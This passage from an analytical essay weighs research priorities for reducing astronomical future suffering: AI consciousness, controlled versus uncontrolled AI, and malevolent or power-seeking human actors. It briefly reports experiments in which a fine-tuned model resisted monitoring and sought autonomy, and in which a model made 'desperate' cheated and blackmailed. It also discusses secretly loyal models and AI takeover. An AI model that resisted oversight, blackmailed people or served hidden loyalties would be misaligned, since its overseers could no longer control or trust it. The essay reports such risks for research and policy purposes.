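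The overlap with academic consciousness research as a whole is much smaller. Rethink Priorities (2024) points out in its research agenda on digital welfare that existing theories focus on humans and other animals, and that few people have examined how they apply to AI. For example, a recent study found that the human hippocampus still processes the meaning of speech under general anaesthesia. This may suggest that a system can process language without being conscious, but the study was about patients.

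The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years studying how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligent behaviour. That is about $60 million a year, more than 70 times what Rethink Priorities' team spent in 2025. If a dollar of Astera's research helps as much with AI sentience as one cent of dedicated work, Astera's spending would be equivalent to $600,000 a year of dedicated work, which is still substantial for such a small field. The ratio probably varies by question, because brain research may help decide between theories of consciousness but won't show what is happening inside a language model.

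### Urgent, premature or misleading?

Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that dismissing the possibility that the most advanced AI systems are conscious is no longer tenable. People who think this possibility is unlikely can still want more research. Butlin puts the average expert estimate of the probability that some AI system is already conscious at around 4.5 percent and considers it about right. Jeff Sebo, who directs the New York University centre, also thinks the probability is low. *Is AI conscious?* (2026) reports his argument that small precautions, such as Anthropic's plan to stop users from being repeatedly cruel to Claude, have few downsides.

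In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Long worries that society could enter a chaotic period of AI development with confused ideas about consciousness and then lock in bad institutions. This is another argument for starting research now, since it would be more useful before such a period than afterwards.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI's chief executive, considers this line of research dangerous. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he states that AI systems don't feel or suffer. He objects to Anthropic training Claude on a document that treats its consciousness as an open question, because he thinks an AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to control.

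Some evidence supports the second point. James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious. It then showed preferences that they hadn't trained, including resistance to monitoring and a desire for autonomy. This is a reason for developers to be careful about what they teach models to believe, but it doesn't justify ending research into whether models can suffer. Training models to deny consciousness could also have side effects. Sharon Berry argues that a model might extend the denial to humans and conclude that their suffering isn't real either, though nobody seems to have tested this.

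Suleyman's own position also creates a need for research. In November, the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reported that he would call for everyone to stop AI development if consciousness began to emerge in training. Someone would first have to detect it, and preferably not only the company training the system, since that company would have to stop its own work.

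Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, share part of Suleyman's worry. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, and that granting AI systems personhood would be disastrous. Neither claim conflicts with studying whether AI systems can suffer, since that research doesn't commit anyone to a particular legal status for AI.

Others think the research is worthwhile but unlikely to give an answer soon. Chalmers argues that none of the available tests can settle whether an AI is conscious. Lucius Caviola, who directs Cambridge Digital Minds, would therefore put strategy, policy and practical work ahead of trying to resolve the metaphysics. This seems right if the aim is certainty, but some decisions only require a comparison, such as which of two designs is less likely to suffer. Precautions that take few resources may also be justified without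 knowing the exact probability.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) instead proposes building AI that is unlikely to be conscious. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* describes one possible method, removing the part of a model that resembles a global workspace. The model would then lose its ability to reason across several steps, and it might still be conscious. If such methods worked without a large loss of ability, they could prevent a great deal of suffering, but choosing what to remove would still require some idea of what consciousness depends on.

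### Thinly covered questions

Someone who wants to reduce s-risks needs to know whether an AI is conscious, whether its experiences are good, neutral or bad, and how intense they are. Helen Yetter-Chappell argues that it is much harder to work out what is good for an AI than whether it has moral status, because its words and behaviour may not reflect its inner states as they do in evolved organisms. Jan Henrik Wasserziehr doubts that silicon-based systems can have good or bad experiences, since they lack the drive for self-preservation that underlies feelings in living things. If he is right, even a vast population of conscious AIs might not suffer.

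The number of subjects is just as uncertain. If a million people talk to the same model at once, there could be one mind or a million. Chalmers thinks the AI that a user talks to is most plausibly something tied to the conversation, not the model as a whole. Counting one mind per conversation instead of one per model could multiply the expected amount of suffering by a million, while lowering the probability of consciousness from 8 to 4 percent would only halve it.

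Most assessments also concern chatbots, even though incidental s-risks could come from very different systems. Rethink Priorities raises the possibility that simple algorithms, such as those that predict film ratings, have feelings they can't express. These algorithms are less likely than language models to have feelings, but there could be far more of them.

Simulated brains raise the question of suffering more directly. In 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had connected a simulated fruit fly brain to a virtual body, though critics dispute that this was a true copy of a fly. The company keeps its simulations short, partly out of caution about what the simulated fly might experience, and plans to simulate a mouse next.

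Longview's 2026 call prioritized AI introspection, legal and governance frameworks, interactions and trade between agents, and field-building. It was open to other work, but its priorities did not include how intense an AI's experiences might be or whether they would be good or bad. Companies are unlikely to fill all of these gaps. Anthropic found that activating a "desperate" pattern in Claude made it more likely to cheat and blackmail, which gives the company a safety reason to study emotion-like states. A company that runs a film recommendation algorithm has no such reason to study whether the algorithm suffers.

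## Strategic research on which interventions reduce suffering

Preventing human extinction does not always reduce expected suffering. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no one from Earth to settle space, so preventing it could increase expected suffering. If an AI killed everyone, it might settle other planets and fill them with machines that can suffer. Preventing the AI takeover could increase or reduce expected suffering, depending on what people would do with the same planets.

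Human survival can also help reduce suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that a superintelligent AI could cause some s-risks but prevent others, and people who keep control of it could use it for prevention. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that fell short of extinction would probably lead to AI arms races and make it harder for groups with different values to compromise. Someone focused on suffering could therefore want to prevent such disasters even if they were unsure whether preventing extinction would help.

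In its early work, CLR concluded that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering. It still advised against opposing other people's hopes of settling space, and recommended trying to make such a future go well if it happened.

### Human-controlled and uncontrolled AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay Tomasik first wrote in 2014, compares an AI that escapes human control with one that pursues human values. The numbers below are in arbitrary units, and Tomasik calls them made up. The totals are not in the essay.

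| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | Human-controlled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that people would consider crazy | −10 | none listed |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none listed | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | none listed | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | none listed | −3.2 |
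| Ways to enlarge the universe or make it last longer | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none listed | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

People have more empathy than most AIs would, so Tomasik expects them to run less painful experiments. But they are also more likely to want worlds full of conscious beings. They might play violent games against monsters that can suffer, or hold a virtual party where nobody cares that spiders are eating insects on the ceiling.

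The totals are too close to favour either kind of AI. If the simulations that people value caused 80 units of suffering instead of 100, human control would have a slightly better total. The type of uncontrolled AI matters even more. An AI that wants less of something, such as cancer, might try to shrink the universe instead of enlarging it. Tomasik suggests this could change the −100 in the table to +50, which would bring the total for uncontrolled AI to −60.

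More research could make some of these guesses more precise. For example, Tomasik considers how many intelligent workers an AI would need once it had built its factories. If simple machines could do most of the work, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might create few minds that can suffer. Another question is how detailed the AI's simulations would be. An exact simulation of a planet might need a computer at least as large as the planet, so the AI would probably simplify most of it. But it might still model the animals closely enough for them to suffer.

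### How one probability can reverse the advice

The table leaves out near misses, in which developers get an AI's values almost right. In one of Tomasik's examples, an AI whose designers wanted more human lives creates huge numbers of simulated people, but it leaves out details to save computing power, and the people develop mental disorders. An AI with random goals has no reason to create people, and if humans still control an AI, they can correct such a mistake. The danger may therefore be greatest when alignment research has made some progress but not enough.

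Suppose an uncontrolled AI would cause 200 units of suffering, a controlled AI 100 and a near miss 1,000. A safety project prevents the uncontrolled AI but has a 10 percent chance of producing a near miss instead of a controlled AI. Expected suffering falls from 200 to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190, so the project helps a little. If the chance of a near miss is 20 percent, expected suffering rises to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 280, and the project does harm. The project breaks even when the chance of a near miss is one in nine, or about 11 percent.

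Nobody can estimate this probability well enough to distinguish 10 percent from 20 percent. The example also favors the project by assuming that a controlled AI causes half as much suffering as an uncontrolled one. With the totals from Tomasik's table, the project would do slight harm even if near misses never happened.

Some alignment research could still reduce expected suffering. If a second project reduced the chance of a near miss from 20 to 5 percent, expected suffering would fall from 280 to 145. Both projects count as "more alignment research", so a donor who cares about suffering has to ask which failures each one makes less likely.

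### AI that fails safely

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) proposes working directly to prevent the worst failures. For AI to bring about a reliably good future, the right people have to build it, know which values to give it, find a way to do so, and perhaps solve some deep problems in decision theory. If each of these had a 50 percent chance, all four would succeed only about 6 percent of the time. Gloor argues that avoiding a limited set of terrible outcomes should be easier than reaching one very specific good one.

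Which measures would help depends on how things go wrong:

- **People control the AI but have bad or careless values.** They might ignore the suffering of nonhuman minds, want to punish their enemies, or give every living person a galaxy to rule without any restrictions, including the psychopaths. Gloor suggests promoting better values and cooperation. An AI that wants to create as much happiness as possible might be able to avoid most of the suffering it causes along the way by giving up 15 percent of that happiness or less, though this figure is only a guess.
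- **The AI is a near miss.** Researchers can compare ways of giving an AI values by how badly each one fails as well as by how often, and solve the worst problems first.
- **The AI is uncontrolled.** Safety researchers can concentrate on the type of AI whose failures would cause the most suffering.

Gloor suggested that the worst type of AI may be one whose goals require few resources. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would put nearly everything it has into making them. Paperclips don't suffer, and every simulation the AI runs leaves it with fewer of them. An AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip has no other use for a galaxy, so it could spend those resources simulating possible threats, and the simulations might contain suffering. An AI that cares only about its own reward signal would be in much the same position, which is why Gloor considered safety work on reinforcement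 learning especially promising. However, such AIs might also be easier to bargain with, since they have little use for most of what they own.

This argument can conflict with Tomasik's. Tomasik would much rather see control fail with an AI that minimises something than with one that maximises something. But an AI whose goal is to eliminate cancer might do so quickly and then spend a galaxy's resources checking that no cancer remains, much like the paperclip protector. This would be better than a maximiser only if the simulations caused less suffering than an enlarged universe, so a developer who guessed wrong would make the failure worse.

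Gloor also proposes *backup goals*, which are simpler, less ambitious goals that take over if an AI's main goal fails certain safety checks. People with different values would have to agree on the checks, and the checks would have to work in an AI that had already gone wrong. If the checks were that reliable, developers might be able to shut the AI down instead. Backup goals are therefore most useful when the AI has become too powerful to shut down, which is also when it is hardest to ensure they work.

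Another proposal, *dummy goals*, is for developers who don't expect their AI to become dangerous. They would test it on a goal that is easy to program, challenging enough to measure progress, and fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly became very powerful. This seems less useful now, because companies train language models on enormous numbers of tasks rather than on a single goal they could swap for a safer one.

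The general idea has remained more relevant than these two proposals. CLR's current work on malevolent personas is also meant to make AI less cruel if alignment fails. Gloor warned that all such projects must avoid speeding up AI development, particularly of the types hardest to control.

### From ranked questions to two agendas

CLR once considered the comparison between controlled and uncontrolled AI its most important research topic. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Research Questions* ranked four topics:

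| Topic | Priority | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering from controlled and uncontrolled AI | 10/10 | Would an uncontrolled AI build animal-like robots or use simpler nanotechnology? |
| Suffering-focused ethics | 8/10 | How many people hold suffering-focused views? |
| AI takeoff | 6/10 | Will one project suddenly pull ahead, or will AI spread gradually through the economy? |
| Anthropic reasoning | 4/10 | Does the fact that we live so early in history suggest that humanity won't last long? |

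(Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that we exist at a particular place and time.)

These priorities were overall judgements, unlike the ratios used earlier to score research areas. Some high-scoring projects weren't difficult, such as improving the Wikipedia article on negative utilitarianism (the view that we should only minimise suffering), which scored 8/10.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now marks this list as out of date. The list refers readers to a 2020 page of priority areas, which CLR also considers outdated. Of the 15 outputs for 2026 on CLR's *Research* page, nine are about personas and six are about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and none is mainly about comparing possible futures.

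The persona stream runs experiments on current language models. The SPI stream is mostly conceptual, although it has begun testing models for commitments that would rule out SPIs and is building a benchmark of how well models reason about them. Both streams are meant to change how AI systems behave, whereas the previous top question was about which systems would be worse.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) turned to experiments partly to build relationships with the companies and safety researchers whose help it expects to need. It also wanted to produce work that outsiders could understand and assess. CLR works on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) because it considers them one of the most robust ways to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs.

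The move towards interventions was also part of an older plan. The organisation, then called the Foundational Research Institute, had said in an early report that it would eventually stop looking for the best intervention and start working on one.

CLR doesn't claim to have answered its old top question, and in November 2025 one of its researchers still gave a version of it as an example of something unclear. The new agendas seem to be a way to depend less on the answer. An AI that enjoys cruelty is dangerous whether or not people stay in control, so researchers can try to prevent it without knowing which of Tomasik's totals is larger.

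CLR still supports strategic research. In June 2026, it launched a programme for research affiliates, who work independently and can pursue questions outside the two agendas. They can also work on automating conceptual research with AI, which CLR expects companies to neglect more than using AI to help with engineering.

### When an intervention is robust

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) calls its main strategic project *strategic readiness*. CLR is trying to find out when an intervention would reliably reduce s-risks and when it might backfire. Its methods include forecasting the next few years of AI progress, planning for different scenarios and modelling what an intervention would do in each. For 2026, CLR planned to work out when it would be safe to put its persona and SPI research into practice, and which events would show that the time had come.

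DiGiovanni's short memo *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* summarises part of this work. It calls an intervention robust if the argument for it doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, including ways of backfiring that nobody has thought of yet.

*Outcome robustness* concerns whether the change one wants to bring about would be good. For example, someone might want to make it more likely that humans, rather than a misaligned AI, settle space. DiGiovanni considers it unclear whether this would be good, because the two futures could differ in so many ways, including how each civilisation would deal with aliens.

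*Implementation robustness* concerns the attempt to change the target, which can fail in two ways. The attempt might move the target in the wrong direction, for example if safety research made AI companies complacent and so made an AI takeover more likely. Or it might succeed but cause a different problem, as in DiGiovanni's example of safety work that increases the risk of extinction from something else, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction.

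An intervention has to pass both tests, but researchers can easily stop after the first. If everyone agreed that an AI that cares about suffering is better than one that doesn't, the goal of creating an AI that cares would be outcome-robust. A project that tries to teach AIs to care could still fail the second test, because it might produce near misses. CLR has applied similar reasoning to its own work by studying when attempts to promote SPIs might undermine them.

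An intervention can be robust without being important. A donor might have to choose between a project that almost certainly does a little good and one that would do far more good if it worked but has a one-third chance of backfiring. The donor can use DiGiovanni's distinction to find the weak point in the argument for each project, but still has to decide how much risk to accept.

### What secrecy does

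CLR has not published most of its strategic readiness research and has used it mainly to guide its own two agendas. It may have good reasons for not publishing it. For example, a detailed analysis of how AIs could make effective threats might help someone who wanted to build an AI that makes them.

Secrecy makes overlap harder to see. Unpublished research has no citations or co-authors to count, so the methods described earlier cannot detect it. A university philosopher could spend a year on an analysis that CLR already has, or CLR could rely on an argument that the philosopher knows how to refute. A donor who looked only at publications would conclude that hardly anyone works on backfire risks, and might pay for the same research twice.

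It also prevents outsiders from checking the results. DiGiovanni's memo explains what robustness means, but not how well personas and SPIs do on both tests. CLR reports that, as far as it knows, other people who have thought a lot about s-risks broadly share its enthusiasm for SPIs. This agreement is stronger evidence for a donor if those people reached their views independently. If five people each have a 70 percent chance of judging an intervention correctly and they judge independently, the majority will be right 84 percent of the time. If four of them rely on the fifth person's analysis, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time. In a field of a few dozen people who read one another's internal documents, the second case is probably closer to the truth.

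CLR could reduce this problem without publishing everything by showing the analysis in confidence to two or three critics from outside the s-risk community and publishing their overall verdict. A donor considering a large grant could ask for this, or at least ask which findings would lead CLR to stop one of its projects.

### Risk factors shared with other aims

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has a much broader research agenda than CLR. It covers suffering-focused ethics, macrostrategy and interventions, and AI is only one of several subjects. CRS also wants research on how to increase concern for all sentient beings, keep malevolent people out of power and improve political systems.

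CRS asks whether most future suffering will be incidental or intentional, and how much of it will come from a few extreme outcomes. The answers could change a donor's priorities considerably. If a few worst cases account for nearly all expected suffering, work on threats and sadism looks better than work on ordinary neglect. CRS also asks how its own efforts might accidentally increase s-risks, and how suffering-focused ethics can avoid becoming a harmful intellectual monoculture.

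Another question is whether to focus on specific interventions or on broad risk factors. A risk factor makes s-risks more likely without being one itself, much as high blood pressure makes several diseases more likely. Political polarisation is an example because, as CRS points out, it makes compromise harder and tends to worsen conflict, which is also a risk factor for s-risks.

S-risk researchers can work on such factors with people who have other aims, and without predicting exactly how an s-risk would happen. But these problems are rarely neglected. CRS asks whether voting reform, citizens' assemblies, public service broadcasting or compulsory voting would be practical ways to reduce polarisation, and raises the possibility that political reform as a whole is too difficult, risky and crowded.

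Some people who work on s-risks recommend keeping many risk factors at fairly safe levels instead of trying to eliminate one, because the worst outcomes may need several at once. That reason alone doesn't justify the advice. Suppose an s-risk requires three independent risk factors, each with a 20 percent chance of being present. The chance of all three is 0.8 percent. A budget that can remove 12 percentage points in total could lower each factor to 16 percent, reducing the chance of all three to 0.16³, or about 0.41 percent. Spending the whole budget on one factor would lower that factor to 8 percent and the chance of all three to 0.08 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.32 percent, so concentrating the budget works better in this example.

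Spreading the budget across factors works better if progress on each one soon becomes difficult. If the whole budget could lower a single factor only from 20 to 14 percent, the total risk would be 0.56 percent. Such diminishing returns are realistic for society as a whole, which has already spent a lot on some of these problems. They are less relevant to a small donor, who can't exhaust the easy opportunities anywhere. The donor should look for the part of a shared problem that others overlook. For example, many people study how to protect democracy, but probably very few study how to keep sadistic people from controlling advanced AI.

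### Global priorities research at universities

*Global priorities research* is the academic field of comparing the world's most pressing problems. Two institutes at Oxford University, both now closed, did much to develop it and related work on existential risk.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) overlaps heavily with the questions CLR and CRS ask. It covers whether there is an important asymmetry between good and bad, including whether the worst plausible futures are worse than the best ones are good, and whether people do too little to avoid the worst. It also covers cluelessness (being unable to tell which action has the best overall consequences), digital minds, and the choice between preventing extinction and improving the future in other ways.

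The institute had a different aim from the s-risk nonprofits. Its philosophers disagreed about basic moral and factual questions and did not promote any particular view. This difference in aim probably matters less for philosophy than for technical research. A test built to make chatbots more reliable may miss the behaviour that could cause an s-risk, but a good argument about asymmetry is equally useful whoever makes it. Academic work on these questions should therefore be discounted much less than most adjacent AI research.

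The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 after nineteen years. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from raising money and hiring from 2020 onwards, so no grant could have paid for new researchers there. In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. It didn't publish its reasons, according to Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. The Decoder reports that the institute, in its final report, regretted not putting more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. Donors who fund university institutes risk the host blocking the work in this way, a risk they don't face with independent nonprofits.

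The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, eight months after publishing its philosophy agenda. It had held 20 academic workshops, and alumni of its economics programme went on to universities including Stanford, MIT and Oxford. Some may continue this research, but they will have to fit it around the demands of ordinary academic departments.

Other organisations have taken over some of the work. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at the Future of Humanity Institute, is now independent. Cambridge still has the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The latter works on extinction and the collapse of civilisation, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research*.

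The nonprofit Forethought is probably the closest successor in strategic research. Its *Follow our research* lists discussions from 2026 on whether to leave the most important decisions to AI, and whether large donors should save their money for a period of very rapid AI progress. The second topic resembles a question on CRS's agenda about whether donors will have better opportunities later. An s-risk donor could use much of this research, but would still have to ask whether its conclusions hold for someone who cares more about avoiding terrible futures than about reaching good ones.

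### Whether strategic research should come first

If an intervention might do harm, finding out first can be worth a lot. Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 40 percent chance of causing 10. Its expected benefit is 6 − 4 = 2. A donor could instead spend a tenth of the budget on a study of whether the project would help, and fund the project only if the study says it would:

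| How often the study is right | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| No study | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 5.4 |

The study is worth doing if it is right more than about 62 percent of the time. Most research could easily meet that standard, but research on the far future might not. CLR made comparing controlled and uncontrolled AI its top priority, but more than a decade after Tomasik's essay, nobody can say with confidence which would cause more suffering.

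DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, doubts that we can make such comparisons, because we can't imagine many of the futures that matter and our intuitions don't account for them precisely enough for us to judge which strategy is better overall. If this is right, no study of an intervention's total effects could be reliable enough to justify its cost.

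Even if this argument is partly right, we can still compare some projects. Nobody knows all the ways a project could backfire, but some projects depend on far more guesses than others. To show that human space settlement reduces suffering, one needs a view on almost everything people might do there. The case for making an AI less sadistic requires fewer assumptions, although doing so could still go wrong.

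Even so, accepting DiGiovanni's conclusion would change decisions. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research, explores what to do when we can't tell which option is best overall. One of its two methods sets aside everyone for whom we can't tell which option is better and considers only the effects on everyone else. Suppose a donor has to choose between s-risk research and helping farm animals now. If the donor has no idea how either choice would affect beings in the distant future, this method counts only the effects on present beings and favors helping the animals.

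The paper concludes that bracketing favours improving the near future over the distant future. A donor convinced by it might stop funding s-risk research, including CLR's. However, bracketing has a serious problem, which is that it can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. The paper argues that someone using bracketing can still avoid a series of choices that would leave them worse off for certain.

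Strategic research has influenced the largest choices in this field by giving people with suffering-focused views reasons to work on conflict and malevolence instead of extinction. It has been much less successful at estimating the effects of particular projects, so donors should expect more from research that could rule out a whole approach than from another attempt to fill in Tomasik's table.

Some questions can also wait. Tomasik points out that a superintelligent AI could answer most intellectual questions better than we can, so answers found now matter mainly if they affect what people do in the next few decades. By this standard, research on anthropic reasoning could usually wait, but a company about to change how it trains its models needs to know soon whether the change could make a near miss more likely.

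Strategic research should come before steps that are hard to reverse, such as persuading an AI company to build a surrogate goal into its models. Experiments on today's models don't need to wait for it, because they can reveal problems that no one would have predicted from theory. CLR's plan for 2026 to hire one strategic researcher and up to three experimenters is a sensible balance, provided the strategic researcher can delay or stop the other projects.

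## Policy research that bears on extreme suffering

Most research on AI governance aims to keep AI under human control. Safety tests before release, incident reports and limits on large training runs serve this aim, and people worried about s-risks can usually support them. But an AI under human control could still cause extreme suffering if it obeys a sadist. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That principle does not specify which humans should have control or what they may do with it.

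A rough way to find the policies that matter especially for s-risks is to ask which would still be useful if AI always did what its operators wanted. Four stand out:

| Policy aim | How it would reduce suffering | Main disciplines | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep malevolent people from gaining power through AI | Fewer rulers who want to cause pain or carry out threats | Psychology, political science | Center for Reducing Suffering, CLR |
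| Prevent permanent concentration of power | Other people can stop a ruler who turns cruel | Political science, law | Forethought |
| Avoid races and war between states with advanced AI | Fewer threats and less hasty use of military AI | International relations | Safe AI Forum, Simon Institute, Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Protect AI systems that might suffer | Owners have to avoid cruel uses and designs | Law, philosophy | Eleos AI |

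The test is imperfect because rules against using AI to design a pandemic also pass it, even though a pandemic wouldn't necessarily cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

### Who studies malevolent leaders

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues for working on the first aim. It defines malevolent people as those with very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others and craving power), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness without guilt) and sadism. It argues that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had such traits. A ruler like them with advanced AI could create suffering on an unprecedented scale, and would probably be more willing than most people to make threats and carry them out.

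Psychologists, management researchers and political scientists already study these traits for other reasons. For example, the systematic review *Relationship Between Leadership, Personality, and the Dark Triad in Workplace* covers how they relate to workers' and managers' job performance. *Child, family, and narcissistic political leadership* (Çifci, 2025) describes Hitler, Putin and Trump as narcissistic and traces this to their families and childhoods. Çifci couldn't give these leaders psychological tests. A study of only famous leaders also can't show whether anyone could have predicted their behaviour, because it leaves out people with similar childhoods who turned out differently.

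Few people study malevolent leaders in order to reduce s-risks, though nobody has published a headcount. CLR published Althaus and Baumann's essay, and the Center for Reducing Suffering includes the subject in its research agenda. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* recommends working on the problem only "sometimes", because the organization knows of fewer promising opportunities than for its top priorities.

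### What existing scholarship offers

Several academic findings are useful for s-risk policy. Dark personality traits tend to occur together, stay fairly stable over a person's life and are partly heritable. Althaus and Baumann cite a study in which American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. But they consider the evidence fairly weak that malevolent leaders increase broader risks, such as war. Historians may also notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm.

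Psychologists now divide traits such as psychopathy and Machiavellianism into parts. According to *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, psychopathy includes meanness and disinhibition, while Machiavellianism includes planfulness. These distinctions are useful because the most dangerous future leader is probably mean and good at planning, but not impulsive. Many psychopathy scales add points for impulsiveness, so they could score such a person lower than an impulsive petty criminal.

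Researchers lack a way to detect people who hide their traits. Most tests are questionnaires or interviews, and a clever person can lie in both. Much of the research on psychopaths uses prison inmates, which leaves out those who never got caught. Brain scans might be harder to fake, but scans developed using diagnosed psychopaths would have the same bias. Asking former colleagues could help, though a skilled manipulator may have charmed or bribed them.

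Personality tests would also miss many ideological fanatics, since a sincere fanatic needn't be a psychopath and could pass even a perfect test for malevolence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil, and accept any means of winning. It attributes 69 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors. The authors classified the events themselves and stress that they aren't historians, but the share would still be large even if they had made a good many mistakes.

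The same essay reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan wanted someone to create a hell if none existed, thought evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and believed that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. The figure was 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Many respondents contradicted themselves on related questions, and endorsing a hypothetical hell has no consequences, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would do with real power. Still, even a much lower rate would be alarming among people who control advanced AI.

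The reception of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* shows how academics and nonprofit researchers can study the same topic but draw on different literatures. Commenting on the essay, a PhD student in sociology listed decades of scholarship on ideology and worried that the authors were repeating existing work. The student also pointed to Indonesia, where anti-communist massacres that the United States supported in the name of freedom killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in 1965–66. One of the authors replied that fanatical anti-communism caused this, and that liberal principles give people grounds to condemn it. Even if that's right, it implies that democracies need safeguards against their own fanatics as well as a lead over autocracies in AI.

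### What a study would have to find to change policy

The most realistic use of a malevolence test is to screen people for privileged access to the most powerful AI systems, much as governments screen people for top-secret clearance. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 20 of them are dangerous. A test flags 16 of the 20, but also 10 percent of the others, which is 98 people. Only 14 percent of those flagged are dangerous, so a flag would justify a closer background check but not a rejection. If the test wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others, 62 percent of those flagged would be dangerous, and an employer might reasonably reject everyone flagged.

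A study would therefore have to measure both kinds of error among people with a strong reason to cheat, such as real applicants for powerful jobs. It would then have to follow them for years to see whether the test predicts abuses of power that an ordinary background check misses. Governments could also misuse such a test by branding their opponents as psychopaths, so the study should compare results from examiners who know a candidate's politics with results from examiners who don't.

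A negative result would also be useful, because it would favour limiting everyone's power rather than trying to identify the most malevolent people. *What is malevolence?* argues that the risk would be considerable even if the people controlling transformative AI were only as malevolent as the general population, and that they would probably be more malevolent.

Suppose ten people in succession have sole control of a dangerous AI system, and each has a 2 percent chance of being malevolent. The chance that at least one of them is malevolent is 18 percent. Screening them with either version of the test above would lower that to about 4 percent. Now suppose instead that ten randomly chosen pairs have control in succession, and both members must approve every important decision. Even without a test, the chance that both members of at least one pair are malevolent would be 0.4 percent. This figure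 is too low, because real conspirators choose one another. But companies could introduce a two-person rule now, whereas a reliable test may be decades away.

### Permanent concentration of power

Limits on individual power also help with the second aim. Many people in government, law and academia work on checks and balances, but 80,000 Hours writes in *Extreme power concentration* that it knows of only a few dozen who focus on how AI could undermine them, and even fewer who do so full time. As of September 2025, it knew of one public grant round on the subject, worth $4 million.

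Researchers have described several ways to seize power. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, but in a scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), one executive and a few trusted researchers use unrestricted access to their company's newest model to consolidate their own power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains why automating the police and the army would be dangerous even without a coup. Governments currently have to avoid antagonising their security forces, whose members can also refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both checks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds less dramatic methods, such as filing patents on an unprecedented scale or using temporary influence to shape regulation.

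In 2025, researchers at Forethought examined AI-enabled coups, including the danger of AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person. They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties and share access to advanced AI more widely.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the fair objection that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself. One also has to explain how the powerful would do harm and why nobody could correct it. The second is easier to explain. If machines do the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings lose their force. AI systems could also preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death, and a single world power would have no foreign rivals.

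It's harder to explain why a completely secure ruler would be cruel. As 80,000 Hours acknowledges, autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so a ruler who couldn't lose it would have less reason to torture dissidents. The remaining motives, such as spite and fanaticism, matter most for s-risks.

This gives an s-risk donor different priorities from other people who worry about concentrated power. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a coup leaves a small group in permanent control, and a 5 percent chance that gradual economic dominance does. Coups tend to favour ruthless people, so suppose 20 percent of groups that take power by coup are cruel, compared with 2 percent of those that gain it through economic dominance. The chance of permanent cruel rule is then 1 percent through a coup and 0.1 percent through economic dominance. Someone who objects equally to any permanent oligarchy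 would worry about both routes equally, while the s-risk donor would give coups ten times as much weight.

These dangers can also arise in democracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different kinds of government. Features such as centralised data, over-reliance on automation and gaps in oversight did not depend in any simple way on the type of regime or on how advanced the AI was.

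Work on power concentration can also backfire. A detailed description of how to seize power might give someone ideas, and if everyone expects a power grab, some may try to seize power first. Stricter government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to stage a coup but easier for officials to do so. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. Model audits and transparency rules seem safer to fund than detailed threat scenarios because they are of little use to someone trying to seize power.

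### Races and war

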